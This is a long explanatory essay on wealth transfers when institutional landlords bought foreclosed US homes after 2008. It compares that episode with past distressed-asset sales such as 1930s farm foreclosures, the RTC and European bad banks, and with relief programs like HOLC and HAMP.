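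Most studies that compare whole neighborhoods or model whole markets find that institutional buying raised prices. Their estimates of the effect differ in size, and nobody has measured precisely how much of the difference comes from missing houses or from flaws in the methods. The large companies own too few houses to be the main cause of the national rise in prices, but they could have a large effect on prices in a suburb where they own one house in eleven, as they did by 2022 in the 1 percent of neighborhoods where their ownership was most concentrated.

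Rents are most likely to fall when landlords add rental houses to an area that has few, and to rise when landlords merge or demand suddenly outgrows supply. The effect on neighbors depends on whether the house was empty before the sale and how well the landlord maintains it.

Researchers have the most trouble establishing what would have happened to each house if the landlord had not bought it. Property records give the buyer and the price, but not whether the next-highest bidder was a family with a mortgage or another landlord, or whether anyone else bid.

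## Who gained and who lost the wealth

In Route Fifty's *How Housing Wealth Transferred From Families to Corporations*, the urbanist Richard Florida claims that more than $220 billion of housing wealth passed from American families to large corporations. The figure is the value of the homes of about 1.5 million households that had gone from owning to renting by 2014, or roughly $147,000 each. But by the article's count, the biggest companies had only about 200,000 houses, which would be worth $29 billion at that price. The companies also paid for those houses, so the $29 billion isn't their gain. Working out who gained requires separating the equity lost before the sale, the discount at the sale, and what the house later earned for its new owner.

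### One Atlanta house

Suppose a family buys a house in suburban Atlanta for $200,000 in 2007, with $20,000 down and a $180,000 mortgage at 6.5 percent. By 2012 the family has paid the loan down to about $168,000, so it has put $32,000 of its own money into the house. The price has fallen 39 percent, to $122,000, which matches the average fall in the areas where Fields and colleagues found the most houses behind the early rent-backed bonds. Much of the drop came late. Kilgour (2026), in *The New Rent Seekers*, a report for the American Economic Liberties Project, puts the fall in Atlanta prices in 2012 alone at 17.7 percent, so a year earlier the house would have been worth about $148,000.

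The $78,000 fall in price wipes out the family's $32,000 and leaves the lender $46,000 short. The next buyer receives none of this money. If anyone gained, it was the previous owner, who sold at the peak.

The lender forecloses and sells the house for $94,000. That is $28,000, or 23 percent, below its normal price, in line with the discount on single-family houses in the Massachusetts study. The lender bears this loss too, unless it pursues the family for the shortfall. An owner who still had equity, as many foreclosed owners probably did, would bear some or all of it. The buyer spends $10,000 on repairs, so its net gain from the discount is $18,000.

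The rest of the buyer's gain comes later. Median prices in Atlanta rose by 121 percent from 2013 to 2024, according to Kilgour. If the house rose as much, it would be worth about $270,000, or $148,000 more than its normal price in 2012. The buyer also collects rent. Invitation Homes took in $333 million from 12,624 Atlanta houses in 2025, or about $2,200 a month each. This house would bring in less, because it is cheap and rents were lower in earlier years. If its rent averages $1,200 a month over twelve years and expenses take 40 percent, the buyer keeps about $104,000.

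| Amount | Size | Who paid or lost it | What the buyer received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in price, 2007–2012 | $78,000 | Family $32,000; lender $46,000 | Nothing |
| Discount at the forced sale | $28,000 | Lender | $18,000 after repairs |
| Rise in price to 2024 | $148,000 | The family missed it | $148,000 |
| Rent after expenses | $104,000 | Tenants, in return for housing | $104,000 |

The buyer makes about $270,000 on an investment of $104,000, and the discount accounts for only 7 percent of that gain. The family loses a different amount. If it had stayed, it would have paid interest, taxes and repairs instead of rent, but by 2024 it would have owed about $120,000 on a $270,000 house, leaving it with $150,000 of equity.

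### What rental houses earn

The Atlanta buyer did unusually well. Eisfeldt and Demers (2015), in *Total Returns to Single Family Rentals*, estimated what rental houses earned in 30 large American cities from 1986 to 2014. Their measure is

total return = (yearly rent after expenses ÷ price) + yearly price growth.

Few of the rented homes in their survey data were houses, so they used the rents of all rented homes to predict what owner-occupied houses of a given size, age and type would rent for. They gave more weight to the cheaper houses that landlords tend to own. Then they subtracted taxes, repairs, management, insurance and vacancies, which together took about 40 percent of the rent. Raising the two largest assumed costs, repairs and management, by a quarter would lower the yearly return by only about 0.25 percentage points.

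| Cities | Net rent | Price growth | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 4.2% | 4.3% | 8.5% |
| Cheapest fifth | 6.1% | 3.1% | 9.2% |
| Most expensive fifth | 2.4% | 5.5% | 7.9% |

A return of 8.5 percent a year, before inflation and without borrowing, is similar to the average return on stocks. Nationally, net rent was far steadier than price growth, typically varying by less than 1 percentage point from year to year, compared with about 7 for price growth. Within cities, houses in cheaper zip codes earned higher returns, but their prices also moved more sharply with the local market.

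On the figures above, the buyer of the Atlanta house earned about 14 percent a year. A buyer who paid the full $122,000 for a house in good repair would have earned about 12 percent. Most of the extra return therefore came from buying near the bottom of the market, and a family with a mortgage could have earned it as easily as a fund.

### The people behind the owner

A company that owns houses passes its profits on to its investors. WBHM's *Here’s what happens when private equity buys homes in your neighborhood* lists wealthy families and pension funds among private equity firms' investors. Money also comes from insurers and from sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments. According to Kilgour, the head of one large landlord said that these two groups had invested $1 trillion too little in houses. Once a landlord lists its shares, anyone with a brokerage account can own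 part of it.

Fund managers take their share of the gain before investors do. Suppose a fund bought the Atlanta house without borrowing, and its manager charged 1.5 percent of the invested money each year plus a fifth of the remaining profit. The manager would receive about $69,000 of the $270,000 gain, and the investors about $200,000. The manager might have contributed very little of the original $104,000.

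Some of the investors' share helps pay for the retirement of teachers and nurses, a few of whom may have lost a house. But when a pension promises a fixed benefit, as many do, a good return mostly reduces what the employer has to contribute. The money may pass through several funds before it reaches ordinary savers, so it is hard to trace how much of the gain they received. The rich own most company shares, so the listed landlords' gains probably went mainly to people who were already well off.

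### The other buyers

Institutional owners bought at most a few percent of the foreclosed homes. Smaller landlords and families moving in bought nearly all the rest, and those who bought at the same time and in the same suburb as the institutions got the same discount and price recovery.

The share of houses owned by investors of all sizes combined barely changed. Gorback and colleagues put it at 12.1 percent in 2010 and 12.4 percent at its peak in 2015, and large rental companies account for most of that increase. Small landlords still own far more houses than large companies do.

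Large companies played a bigger part in Atlanta. The area gained 63,983 rental houses between 2012 and 2018, and Invitation Homes alone acquired 18 percent of them, according to Hafley's *Scaling Up and Stretching Out*. The other 82 percent went to other landlords, some of them also large.

Families who could get a mortgage in 2012 may have gained the most relative to the money they put in. A family that bought the Atlanta house for $122,000 with 10 percent down, or $12,200, would have gained $148,000 from the rise in price. A household with a foreclosure on its credit report could not make that purchase.

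### Estimates of what Atlanta lost

The best-known local estimate covers people who never got to buy. Brian An, a public policy researcher at Georgia Tech, analyzed more than a million sales in the Atlanta area from 2007 to 2016. He excluded bulk sales of foreclosed homes because ordinary buyers could not bid for them, and he defined large investors as those that bought at least 50 houses in a single year. Neighborhoods where these investors bought heavily lost more homeowners than similar neighborhoods, after allowing for income, new building and other differences. According to *I studied 1 million home sales in metro Atlanta* (An, 2023), large investors accounted for a quarter of the decline in homeownership in the average neighborhood, while smaller investors had no measurable effect.

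An then put a value on the lost ownership. Kilgour gives the total as nearly $5 billion, or more than $4,000 per would-be buyer. Dividing the total by the average gives about 1.2 million people, but institutional investors own only about 72,000 houses in the area. The average must therefore include many people who never lost a house to an investor, while those who did lost far more than $4,000 each.

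The total may also overstate the equity involved. In Georgia Tech's *Investors Force Black Families Out of Home Ownership, New Research Shows*, An describes the losses as the "home values that would have gone to individual homebuyers". A family that buys a $150,000 house with 10 percent down starts with $15,000 of equity, which grows only as the family repays the loan or prices rise. An calls his estimate conservative, and it may be for the number of houses, but a house is worth much more than a new buyer's equity in it.

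Large investors accounted for three-quarters of the decline in Black homeownership and had almost no effect on white homeownership. Kilgour estimates that Black buyers bore $3.5 billion of the lost equity, or more than $12,000 each, while Georgia Tech puts their share above $4 billion. The investors favored lower-income suburbs where most residents were not white and houses were cheap relative to the income they could bring in. An's data can't show whether the firms chose Black neighborhoods because of race or only because prices there were low.

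An and Nicholas Polimeni later estimated that corporate landlords of every size cost neighborhoods in the city of Atlanta $1.25 billion between 2011 and 2021, counting gains at purchase, during rental and at resale. More than half of this, $681 million, fell on Black neighborhoods, according to Atlanta Daily World's *Atlanta's Black Communities Lost $681 Million in Home Equity* (2024). Polimeni told Rough Draft Atlanta (2024) that the worst-hit neighborhood, Bush Mountain, lost nearly $4,000 per family in 2019, almost a tenth of the average income there. He added that the figure was not exact and that the money had not come out of the families' incomes.

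Part of the $1.25 billion rests on a finding that corporations paid about 37 percent less than individuals for the same property, a much larger discount than the roughly 11 percent found elsewhere for cash buyers. If the estimates of fair market value don't account for damage such as a leaking roof, a run-down house will appear underpriced when a company buys it and overpriced when the company resells it after repairs. Some of the measured loss may therefore be the cost of repairs.

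### Wealth inequality after the crash

Middle-class households lost wealth even if they kept their homes. In *Income and Wealth Inequality in America, 1949-2016*, Kuhn, Schularick and Steins (2019) combined old and modern consumer surveys to follow seven decades of household wealth. They found that a typical middle-class family has most of its wealth in a house bought with debt, while the rich mostly own businesses and shares. A housing boom therefore tends to narrow the wealth gap, and a stock market boom tends to widen it. After 2007, house prices collapsed while stocks soon recovered, and wealth inequality rose more sharply than at any other time since the Second World War.

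Debt made the losses larger. In 2016 the middle 60 percent of households had debts equal to 58.9 percent of their net worth, compared with 2.4 percent for the richest 1 percent, according to Money and Banking's *On the Distribution of Wealth*. At those ratios, a 20 percent fall in the value of their assets would cost the middle group about 32 percent of its net worth and the richest about 20 percent.

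Inequality would have risen this way even if no house had changed hands, but forced sales made the loss permanent. Between 1971 and 2007 the wealth of the poorer half of Americans doubled relative to their income, almost entirely because house prices rose. A family that lost its house near the bottom of the market did not gain when prices rose again. Kuhn and colleagues also found that the crisis hit Black households especially hard and undid the little progress they had made in the 2000s. The typical Black household has less than 15 percent of the wealth of the typical white household.

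Spain had similar swings. Martínez-Toledano (2022), in *House Price Cycles, Wealth Inequality and Portfolio Reshuffling*, used tax data, surveys and national accounts to study two housing cycles there over four decades. Wealth inequality fell in the booms, mainly because households' capital gains differed. It rose again in the busts, mainly because households differed in how much they saved and what they did with their investments. The richest timed the market better and seemed to find it easier to move their money. Someone who owns several apartments can sell some and keep the rest, which a family with only one home can't do. The study follows whole portfolios, so it doesn't establish that rich Spaniards bought the homes that poorer ones lost.

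### Payment for a risk

Defenders of the early institutional buyers argue that they took a risk others refused and that their bids supported prices for everyone who still owned a home. The risk was real. In 2012, one in 244 Atlanta homes faced foreclosure, compared with one in 637 nationally. Nobody knew whether prices had stopped falling, and no one had yet run thousands of scattered houses at a profit.

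The Atlanta house provides a rough test of whether the return was more than fair compensation for that risk. If prices had fallen another 17.7 percent in the first year and then grown at the long-run average of 4.3 percent, the buyer would still have earned between 10 and 11 percent a year with the same rent. Rental houses earned 8.5 percent on average. The rent was high enough relative to the price to make up for another bad year. The terms were therefore very good for a buyer who could find tenants and control repairs, though nobody had yet proved that part of the business. The early funds deserved some reward for trying it, but probably less than they received.

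Many families were willing to take the risk of buying a home but couldn't get a mortgage. Part of the funds' profit therefore came from having the cash to buy without one.

The claim about prices is partly true. In an April 2025 draft, Gorback and colleagues estimated that a typical difference in rental companies' share of a neighborhood's houses raised prices by 1.58 percentage points. That is about $1,900 on a $122,000 house, which could help a few underwater owners sell without a loss. But their later results, broken down by period, show little effect on prices before 2015, when owners most needed the support. Higher prices also cost the next buyers as much as they give current owners, and after 2012 many would-be buyers were families who had lost a house in the crash.

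## Other crises in which distressed assets changed hands

Forced sales don't always leave ownership concentrated. Large landlords kept most of the houses they bought after 2008, but American lenders that took over a great deal of farmland in the 1930s had sold most of it by 1946, largely to farmers. Whether ownership stays concentrated depends on who can buy, how soon the usual buyers recover, and what the new owner wants the asset for.

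### Farms in the 1930s

Farmland prices peaked in 1920, a decade before the Depression. If its price followed the national average, a farm worth $17,000 that year would have been worth $11,500 in 1930 and about $7,300 in 1933. A family that had borrowed half the price at the peak and repaid little would have owed more than the farm was worth by 1933. It would also have struggled to make its payments, because farmers' cash income fell from $11.3 billion in 1929 to $4.7 billion in 1932, according to *The Farm Real Estate Situation*, Regan and Johnson's 1942 report for the US Department of Agriculture.

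In the year to March 1933, nearly 39 of every thousand farms changed hands because the owner could not pay a debt secured on the land. Fewer than one transfer in five was voluntary. The neighbors who would normally have bought were short of money too. Working farmers made 72 percent of voluntary purchases in 1930 but 53 percent in 1933, while the share of buyers with jobs outside farming rose from 24 to 41 percent.

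Lenders kept many of the foreclosed farms. Life insurance companies, which invested their customers' premiums in farm mortgages, had $120 million in foreclosed farms in January 1930 and $713 million in January 1937. The other large holders were commercial banks, state credit agencies and the land banks, which lent to farmers under federal law. Together these lenders had about $1.06 billion in foreclosed farms at the start of 1937.

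The insurers' total hardly changed over the next three years. It included farms they had already sold on contract, meaning that the buyer pays in installments and the seller keeps the title until the buyer has paid enough. In Iowa, insurers held title to about 2.8 million acres at the start of 1941, but only 1.7 million were still for sale.

Then the war raised demand for food. Cash farm income reached $11.8 billion in 1941, and mortgages were cheap and easy to get. By January 1943 the insurers' investment had fallen to $488 million. By 1946 corporations had sold nearly all of their foreclosed farms in most parts of the country.

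Much of the land returned to farmers, though often not to the families that had lost it. Active farmers made about two-thirds of voluntary purchases between 1939 and 1941, and about half of these buyers had been tenants. The federal land banks sold about half of their farms to former tenants in 1940 and 1941. Some of the families that had lost land may have been among these tenants, but the sales figures don't identify them.

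Lenders had little reason to hold out for a better price. Land values barely moved between 1937 and 1941, and in 1942 they were only about 25 percent above their 1933 low, so an insurer that had kept a farm for those nine years had gained little except rent. Regan and Johnson add that the lenders' large stock of unsold farms held prices down, which helped the next buyers. House prices in Atlanta, by contrast, more than doubled in the eleven years after 2013.

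### North Dakota's deadline

North Dakota suffered more than most states. Its farm income fell from $299 million in 1925 to $71 million in 1932, according to *An Analysis of House Bill 782* (Fleming, 1968). By 1933, 78 percent of federal land bank loans there were delinquent, and 93 of every thousand farms went through a forced sale that year. About a third of the state's farmers lost their farms between 1930 and 1944.

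In June 1932 North Dakota voters approved a law against corporate farming by 114,496 votes to 85,932. According to the text in the North Dakota Legislature's *Initiated Measures*, the law barred corporations from farming and from holding land they did not need for their business. A lender could still foreclose on a farm, but it had to sell the land within ten years and could farm it in the meantime. If the lender missed the deadline, the title passed to the county, which had to auction the land within a year and give the lender the proceeds, minus costs. Cooperatives were exempt if at least three-quarters of their members were farmers.

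One Minnesota corporation argued that it should not have to sell because it could not do so at a profit within ten years. The US Supreme Court upheld the order to sell.

Corporations owned 5.8 percent of North Dakota's farmland in 1929, 8.2 percent in 1934 and 9.7 percent in 1939, after which their share began to fall. Lenders across the country were selling at about the same time because farmers could afford to buy again. Fleming credits the ten-year rule for the decline in North Dakota. The rule probably helped, and Regan and Johnson report that limits on ownership in some states made lenders sell more aggressively. But the first deadline for selling did not arrive until 1942, and a lender that foreclosed in 1937 could wait until 1947.

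Iowa had a similar buildup. Corporations' share of its farmland rose from 11.2 percent to 11.9 percent between January 1937 and January 1939, according to Murray's *Corporate land, foreclosures, mortgage debt and land values in Iowa, 1939*. They transferred 558,000 acres to individuals over those two years but acquired 791,000. Corporations were able to sell land before the war, but not as fast as foreclosures added to their holdings.

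By luck, the deadline in North Dakota's law came in 1942, when farmers were no longer poor. If they had been, it would have forced land onto a market where the usual buyers had no money and corporations could not bid. Individuals with cash from outside farming might then have bought the land very cheaply.

The law also made inheritance harder for some of the families it protected. Fleming points out that farmers could not use a corporation to leave shares in one working farm to several children, so some families had to divide the land or sell it. The law stayed popular even so, and in 2016, 76 percent of voters rejected the legislature's attempt to exempt dairy and pig farms, according to Ballotpedia's *North Dakota Corporate Dairy and Swine Farming Referendum, Referred Measure 1*.

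### Farms again in the 1980s

Farmland boomed in the 1970s and crashed in the 1980s. Life insurers joined the boom late, when land prices and interest rates were both high. *Life Insurance Company Mortgage Lending to U.S. Agriculture* (Stam, Koenig and Wallace, 1995) reports that the delinquent share of the insurers' farm mortgage debt rose from 1.5 percent in early 1980 to 19.9 percent in mid-1986.

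Lenders again acquired farms, but fewer than before. Their holdings peaked at $3.8 billion in June 1987, or 0.69 percent of the value of American farmland and farm buildings. Few farms are for sale in any year, so lenders' holdings equaled 24 percent of the acreage sold in 1987, enough to affect prices in the worst-hit regions. Critics accused lenders of dumping land on a weak market and of evicting farmers without giving them a chance to buy back their land, though some lenders leased farms back to the former owners.

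Regulations limited how long commercial banks and the Farm Credit System, a network of farm lenders with ties to the federal government, could keep foreclosed land. Insurers had more freedom, and while some sold quickly, others rented the farms out and waited for prices to recover. Insurers' foreclosed holdings fell from $1.6 billion in December 1987 to $110 million in June 1994.

Foreclosure nevertheless gave insurers experience as landowners, and some kept the best farms as investments. Their direct investment in farmland, including farms they had bought by choice, grew from $241 million in 1979 to $2.6 billion in 1994. This was only 0.36 percent of the nation's farmland by value, and most of it was far from the Midwestern farms at the center of the crisis. Between 1989 and 1994 the insurers' holdings in the Corn Belt fell from $431 million to $123 million, while those on the Pacific coast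 rose from $708 million to $1.2 billion. In 1994 they owned about 4 percent of farmland by value in Washington State but only 0.01 percent in Iowa.

The two farm crises suggest that a lender can hold a large share of an asset for several years without becoming its permanent owner. After the 1980s, insurers kept the farms that suited them as investments.

### The Resolution Trust Corporation

In the same decade, the federal government ended up owning property from failed savings banks. These banks had traditionally lent to home buyers, but deregulation let them move into commercial real estate, where they had little experience. Almost 3,000 American banks and savings institutions failed or needed help between 1980 and 1994, according to *Managing the Crisis*, a history by the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits.

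Congress created the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) in 1989 to sell insolvent savings banks or close them and dispose of their assets. It eventually received $105 billion in funding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Resolution Trust Corporation*. The forced seller was therefore a public agency, which could in principle have waited to sell. But empty buildings cost money to maintain, and unpaid loans can lose value if nobody pursues the borrowers.

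The RTC sold some assets directly and others at regional and national auctions. It also turned loans into bonds and formed partnerships with investors. By the time it closed at the end of 1995, it had dealt with 747 institutions and recovered about 87 percent of their assets' $455 billion book value, according to Lawson (2020), who puts the taxpayers' loss at $87.6 billion. The Heritage Foundation's *First Thoughts on the New Resolution Trust Corporation* gives $394 billion of assets and a public cost of $124 billion. The higher cost probably includes savings banks that failed before the RTC existed.

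The 87 percent recovery rate is a poor measure of the discount on distressed buildings because the average includes securities and sound loans, which usually sell for close to their book value.

Bulk sales raise money quickly but exclude anyone who can't pay for a whole portfolio. As a compromise, the Resolution Trust Corporation (RTC) formed partnerships in which it sold a private investor a share in a pool of assets. The investor managed and sold the assets, then split the profits with the RTC.

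Suppose a pool of unpaid loans has a face value of $100 million, but the best bid today is $40 million. Under a partnership, the investor pays the RTC $20 million for half. Over three years, the investor collects debts and sells buildings, bringing in $60 million after costs. The RTC gets half of that, for a total of $50 million. At an interest rate of 7 percent, the later $30 million is worth about $24.5 million today, so the RTC receives about $44.5 million in today's money, compared with $40 million from an immediate sale. If the pool brings in only $30 million, the RTC receives about $32 million in today's money, less than it would have received by selling everything at once.

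The RTC created 72 such partnerships between December 1992 and October 1995. The FDIC reports that they recovered more than conventional sales, even after allowing for the delay. That supports the idea that the public can capture some of the recovery by keeping a share. But this is an agency's assessment of its own program, and some of the extra money may have come from good timing, since the partnerships began when the property market was starting to improve.

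The partnerships were also set up to sell the assets, so the RTC's first buyers were often not the final owners. But the sales had a lasting effect because these buyers learned how to buy distressed property in bulk. Colony Capital and Starwood Capital both started in 1991, made some of their early deals in assets from failed savings banks, and later built portfolios of rental houses.

### Bad banks in Ireland and Spain

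After the 2008 crisis, Ireland and Spain each created a "bad bank", an institution that takes over troubled loans and property so that ordinary banks can keep lending. Ireland's National Asset Management Agency (NAMA), set up in 2009, bought loans with a face value of €74 billion for about €32 billion, or 43 percent of face value. Spain's SAREB, set up in 2012, paid about €51 billion for loans and property from savings banks that the state had rescued. Loans made up about four-fifths of this.

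Both dealt mostly with property developers' debts rather than family mortgages, so they affected households less directly than the American foreclosures did. They influenced who would own apartments and building land, and on what terms families could later rent or buy.

NAMA's 57 percent discount reflected how far the property behind the loans had fallen in value, and the buyer was the state, so it was not a fire-sale discount. Private buyers got discounts later. In 2014 NAMA sold its Northern Irish loans to the American fund Cerberus for a little under 30 percent of their face value. Banks also sold directly to funds. In 2017 Spain's Banco Popular sold Blackstone, the founder of Invitation Homes, 51 percent of a business holding property and loans with a gross book value of about €30 billion. The deal valued those assets at about €10 billion.

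The public did much better in Ireland than in Spain. NAMA held many assets while the Irish economy recovered, and it repaid its debts and made a surplus of several billion euros. Spain's SAREB lost money year after year, and the state took majority control in 2022. The following year the government announced plans to provide up to 50,000 affordable homes from SAREB's housing and land, so some of the property may end up in public hands more than a decade after the crisis.

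The share of Irish households that owned their home fell from about 70 percent in the 2011 census to 66 percent in 2022. In Spain, the share of people living in a home their household owned fell from about 80 to 76 percent over the same period. Foreign funds can account for only part of these declines, since unemployment and stricter lending also kept people from buying. Individuals still own the large majority of rented homes in Spain. Large landlords matter more in Dublin's apartment market, where the investment trust Ires bought hundreds of apartments from NAMA's borrowers and became the country's largest private landlord.

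The effect on tenants is harder to isolate. A fund that buys an occupied building may raise the rent when leases end, but rents in Dublin and Madrid rose across the market as people found work again and builders completed few homes. Attributing the increase to the funds would require neighborhood comparisons like those researchers have made in the United States.

### Companies in East Asia

The assets that changed hands in East Asia in 1997 and 1998 were companies, not homes or other household property. The crisis is still a useful comparison because foreign buyers had money when local buyers did not.

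The theory is the same as for the airline that has to sell planes when its rivals are short of money. A Thai furniture maker with plenty of export orders might be unable to renew a bank loan, and a foreign competitor with dollars could then buy the company cheaply. The fall of the Thai currency would lower the price in dollars even further.

Aguiar and Gopinath (2005), in *Fire-Sale Foreign Direct Investment and Liquidity Crises*, tested this account with company-level data. Foreign acquisitions in East Asia rose by 91 percent between 1996 and 1998, while domestic mergers declined. Companies' cash shortages helped explain both the rise in foreign purchases and the lower prices. Cash did not play the same role in normal years or in countries in the region that avoided the crisis.

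Aguiar and Gopinath estimate that the fall in companies' cash accounts for about a quarter of the increase in foreign purchases in industries that compete internationally. The rest must have had other causes, such as several governments' decisions to relax their limits on foreign ownership during the crisis. A 91 percent rise in purchases doesn't measure how much of the economy foreigners came to own, because that also depends on how many deals there were before.

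*Fire-Sale FDI or Business as Usual?* disputes that such deals are unusual, finding that foreign firms' crisis purchases, and their later resales, looked much like those in ordinary times. (FDI, or foreign direct investment, means buying or building a business abroad.) Both papers can be right if a crisis leads to more foreign purchases but buyers then treat the companies like any others. In that case, most of the companies bought in 1998 would have stayed in foreign hands about as long as companies bought in a normal year.

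### Which transfers lasted

| Episode | Who had to sell | Who took the assets | Evidence on price | Later ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US farms, 1930s | Farm families | Insurers, land banks, other lenders | Land fell 57% from 1920 to 1933 | Lenders sold most farms by 1946, many to farmers |
| US farms, 1980s | Farm families | Insurers, banks, farm credit lenders | Sharp fall in land values | Insurers sold most foreclosed land but kept some as investments |
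| Failed US savings banks, 1989–1995 | A public agency | Banks, investors, partnerships | About 87% of book value across all assets | Many first buyers resold |
| Ireland | Rescued banks | NAMA, then funds | NAMA paid 43% of face value | Large landlords grew in Dublin |
| Spain | Rescued banks | SAREB and funds | Blackstone deal at about a third of gross book value | Funds kept some homes; SAREB's may become public housing |
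| East Asian companies, 1997–1998 | Firms short of cash | Foreign firms | Lower prices, partly due to lack of cash | Resales similar to normal times |

Distressed assets tend to return to their usual owners when those owners' finances recover before prices do. Farm incomes and credit improved around 1941, while land was still cheap, so tenants could buy. After 2008, however, house prices recovered before many former owners could get another mortgage.

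Whether a new owner keeps an asset also depends on the owner's business. An insurer that forecloses on farms sells them to individual families to recover its money. A rental company buys houses to keep, and its investors can cash out by selling their shares. Similarly, foreign competitors bought East Asian companies that they intended to run.

A legal deadline can make a reluctant owner sell without giving anyone the money to buy. In a slump it would mostly help whoever still had cash, unless the law also restricted who could bid or the government lent to the people it wanted as owners. The Farm Security Administration, a federal agency, lent to tenants who wanted to buy farms. Its outstanding loans to them grew from $32 million in January 1940 to $113 million two years later. That was under 2 percent of all farm mortgage debt, so most buyers must have relied on ordinary credit and their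 own rising incomes.

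## Policies that kept owners in their homes

Federal loans helped some farm tenants buy land in the early 1940s, after other families had lost it. Congress acted earlier for homeowners, creating the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) in June 1933 to take over mortgages heading for foreclosure. By then many states had temporarily banned foreclosures, which gave families time but left their debts unchanged.

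### Rewriting a million mortgages

A borrower in default could apply to the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, which appraised the house and offered to buy the mortgage from the lender. It paid mainly in its own bonds, then wrote the borrower a new loan that covered what it had paid for the old mortgage, any overdue taxes and often some repairs. Many lenders were reluctant to take the bonds until April 1934, when the federal government guaranteed them in full. After that, lenders were clearly better off with a safe bond paying 3 or 4 percent than with a mortgage in default.

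*An HOLC Primer* (Fishback, Rose and Snowden, 2013) reports that the new loans charged 5 percent interest and ran for 15 years, when private lenders charged even safe borrowers 6 to 8 percent. A loan could not exceed 80 percent of the appraised value, which might have excluded many families because prices had collapsed. The HOLC softened this limit by appraising generously. *History and Policies of the Home Owners' Loan Corporation* (Harriss, 1951) describes the appraisal as an average of three figures: the market price; the cost of the land and rebuilding, less depreciation; and the value implied by ten years of rents. If a house would have sold for $3,000 but the other two figures were $4,500 each, the appraisal would be $4,000, and the family could borrow $3,200 instead of $2,400. If the debt was still too large, the HOLC asked the lender to forgive the rest. More than half of lenders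 recovered everything they were owed.

The HOLC received nearly 1.9 million applications and refinanced 1,017,821 mortgages, about a fifth of the mortgages on nonfarm owner-occupied homes. It later foreclosed on 198,141 of these borrowers, or 19.4 percent.

The design of the loans contributed to these foreclosures. Many borrowers paid only interest until June 1936, because the HOLC expected them to have found work by then. Payments on a $3,000 loan then rose from $12.50 a month to about $28 for the next 12 years. But unemployment was still 14 percent in 1937 and reached 19 percent in 1938, and foreclosures surged. In 1939 Congress let the HOLC extend loans to 25 years, and the interest rate fell to 4.5 percent.

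The HOLC attributed 67 percent of the foreclosures to borrowers' refusal to pay or lack of cooperation, and only 18 percent to total inability to pay. This is hard to believe, since the surge came just after payments had more than doubled for many people who were still looking for work. Foreclosure rates ranged from about 11 percent in the Mountain and Pacific states to over 40 percent in New York and Massachusetts.

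The HOLC tried not to flood the market with the houses it took. It repaired them, rented most of them out and waited, so its sales peaked two years after its foreclosures did. It still lost $310 million on them. Harriss reports that the HOLC as a whole closed in 1951 with a slight profit, but Fishback and colleagues argue that its accounts omit some of the government's costs and that taxpayers probably lost a small amount. They estimate that the government's guarantee provided a subsidy worth about 12 percent of the loans, or roughly $370 million.

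About 820,000 people who borrowed from the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) avoided foreclosure, but some of them would have kept their homes without its loans. In a sample of borrowers from three northeastern states, more than half had substantial equity even at Depression prices.

### Paying servicers to modify loans

In 2009 the U.S. government left troubled mortgages with the lenders and investors who held them and paid servicers to change the terms. Its Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) covered people who lived in the home, had taken out the loan before 2009 and owed no more than $729,750. Their mortgage payment had to exceed 31 percent of their gross income, and the modification would lower it to that level. Borrowers first had to keep up the lower payments for a trial period.

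The servicer also had to check that a modification would bring in more money than leaving the loan alone. For the family that owes $214,000 at 6.5 percent on a house worth $187,500, rewriting the loan at 4 percent over 40 years would lower the monthly payment from $1,420 to $894. To a lender that could earn 6.5 percent elsewhere, those payments are worth about $153,000 today. A foreclosure might bring in $144,000, if the house sold at the 23 percent discount found in Massachusetts. The lender therefore gains from the modification if the family keeps paying. If an early second default would leave the lender with only $130,000, modifying is still the better choice as long as the chance of that default is below about 37 percent.

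The servicer decides whether to modify a mortgage, but on many loans the money belongs to someone else. A servicer earned perhaps $400 to $1,000 a year on a $200,000 mortgage, which did not pay for many hours of phone calls and paperwork. The Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) therefore paid servicers $1,000 for each completed modification and up to $1,000 a year for three years if the borrower kept paying. Borrowers could earn a $1,000 reduction in their debt each year for five years. A successful modification could cost the government $9,000 in these incentives, plus its share of the payment reduction.

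The US government set aside $75 billion for the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) and expected it to help three to four million homeowners by the end of 2012. *Policy Intervention in Debt Renegotiation* (Agarwal, Amromin and colleagues, 2013) estimates that HAMP led to about one million additional permanent modifications and 600,000 fewer foreclosures. To separate the program's effect from that of the wider economy, it compares loans on owner-occupied homes with similar loans on investors' properties, which did not qualify until mid-2012. HAMP mostly added to the modifications that servicers were already making without a subsidy, with every 100 HAMP modifications raising the total by about 84.

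The Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP) fell short partly because a few large servicers modified loans at half the rate of the others, even for similar borrowers. These servicers had also been slow before HAMP, and their staff had less training and heavier workloads. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if they had kept pace with the rest, HAMP would have produced about 70 percent more modifications, though the total would still have been only about 1.7 million. Paperwork and eligibility rules also limited the program, since only about 53 percent of trial modifications became permanent.

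Loan modifications had lasting benefits for the borrowers who received them. Bayer and colleagues found that seriously delinquent borrowers whose loans had been modified held close to $200,000 in home equity on average by 2022, compared with just over $100,000 for similar borrowers without a modification.

### Lower payments or less debt

A lender can help a borrower by forgiving debt or by lowering the monthly payment. Many economists favored forgiving debt after 2008 because so many owners owed more than their homes were worth. *Liquidity versus Wealth in Household Debt Obligations* (Ganong and Noel, 2020) examines which works better, using loan modifications that changed only the debt or only the payment.

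Suppose two neighbors each owe $214,000 and pay $1,420 a month. One lender forgives $20,000 but leaves the payment unchanged for now. The other forgives nothing but stretches the loan to 40 years, which lowers the payment to about $1,253. Comparing such borrowers directly could mislead, since lenders may forgive more debt when a borrower is in deeper trouble. Ganong and Noel therefore used a regression discontinuity, which compares borrowers just above and just below a cutoff in the rules, who should be alike in everything except the help they get. They also compared how groups with different loan modifications changed over time.

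Forgiving debt without lowering the payment had no effect on default or household spending. Extending the loan term to lower the payment had large effects on both, which fits the finding that most defaulters had run out of cash. The neighbor whose debt was forgiven is still $6,500 underwater and still has to pay $1,420 this month, while the neighbor whose loan was extended has $167 more to spend.

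Extending a loan's term also costs the lender much less. If the interest rate stays at 6.5 percent and the borrower pays in full, the lender gets its money later, with interest, and loses nothing. The first neighbor's lender gives up $20,000. Debt can still matter despite Ganong and Noel's result. A large enough reduction in it would let an underwater owner sell, and lenders can also use a reduction to lower the payment.

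### Replacing the lost wage

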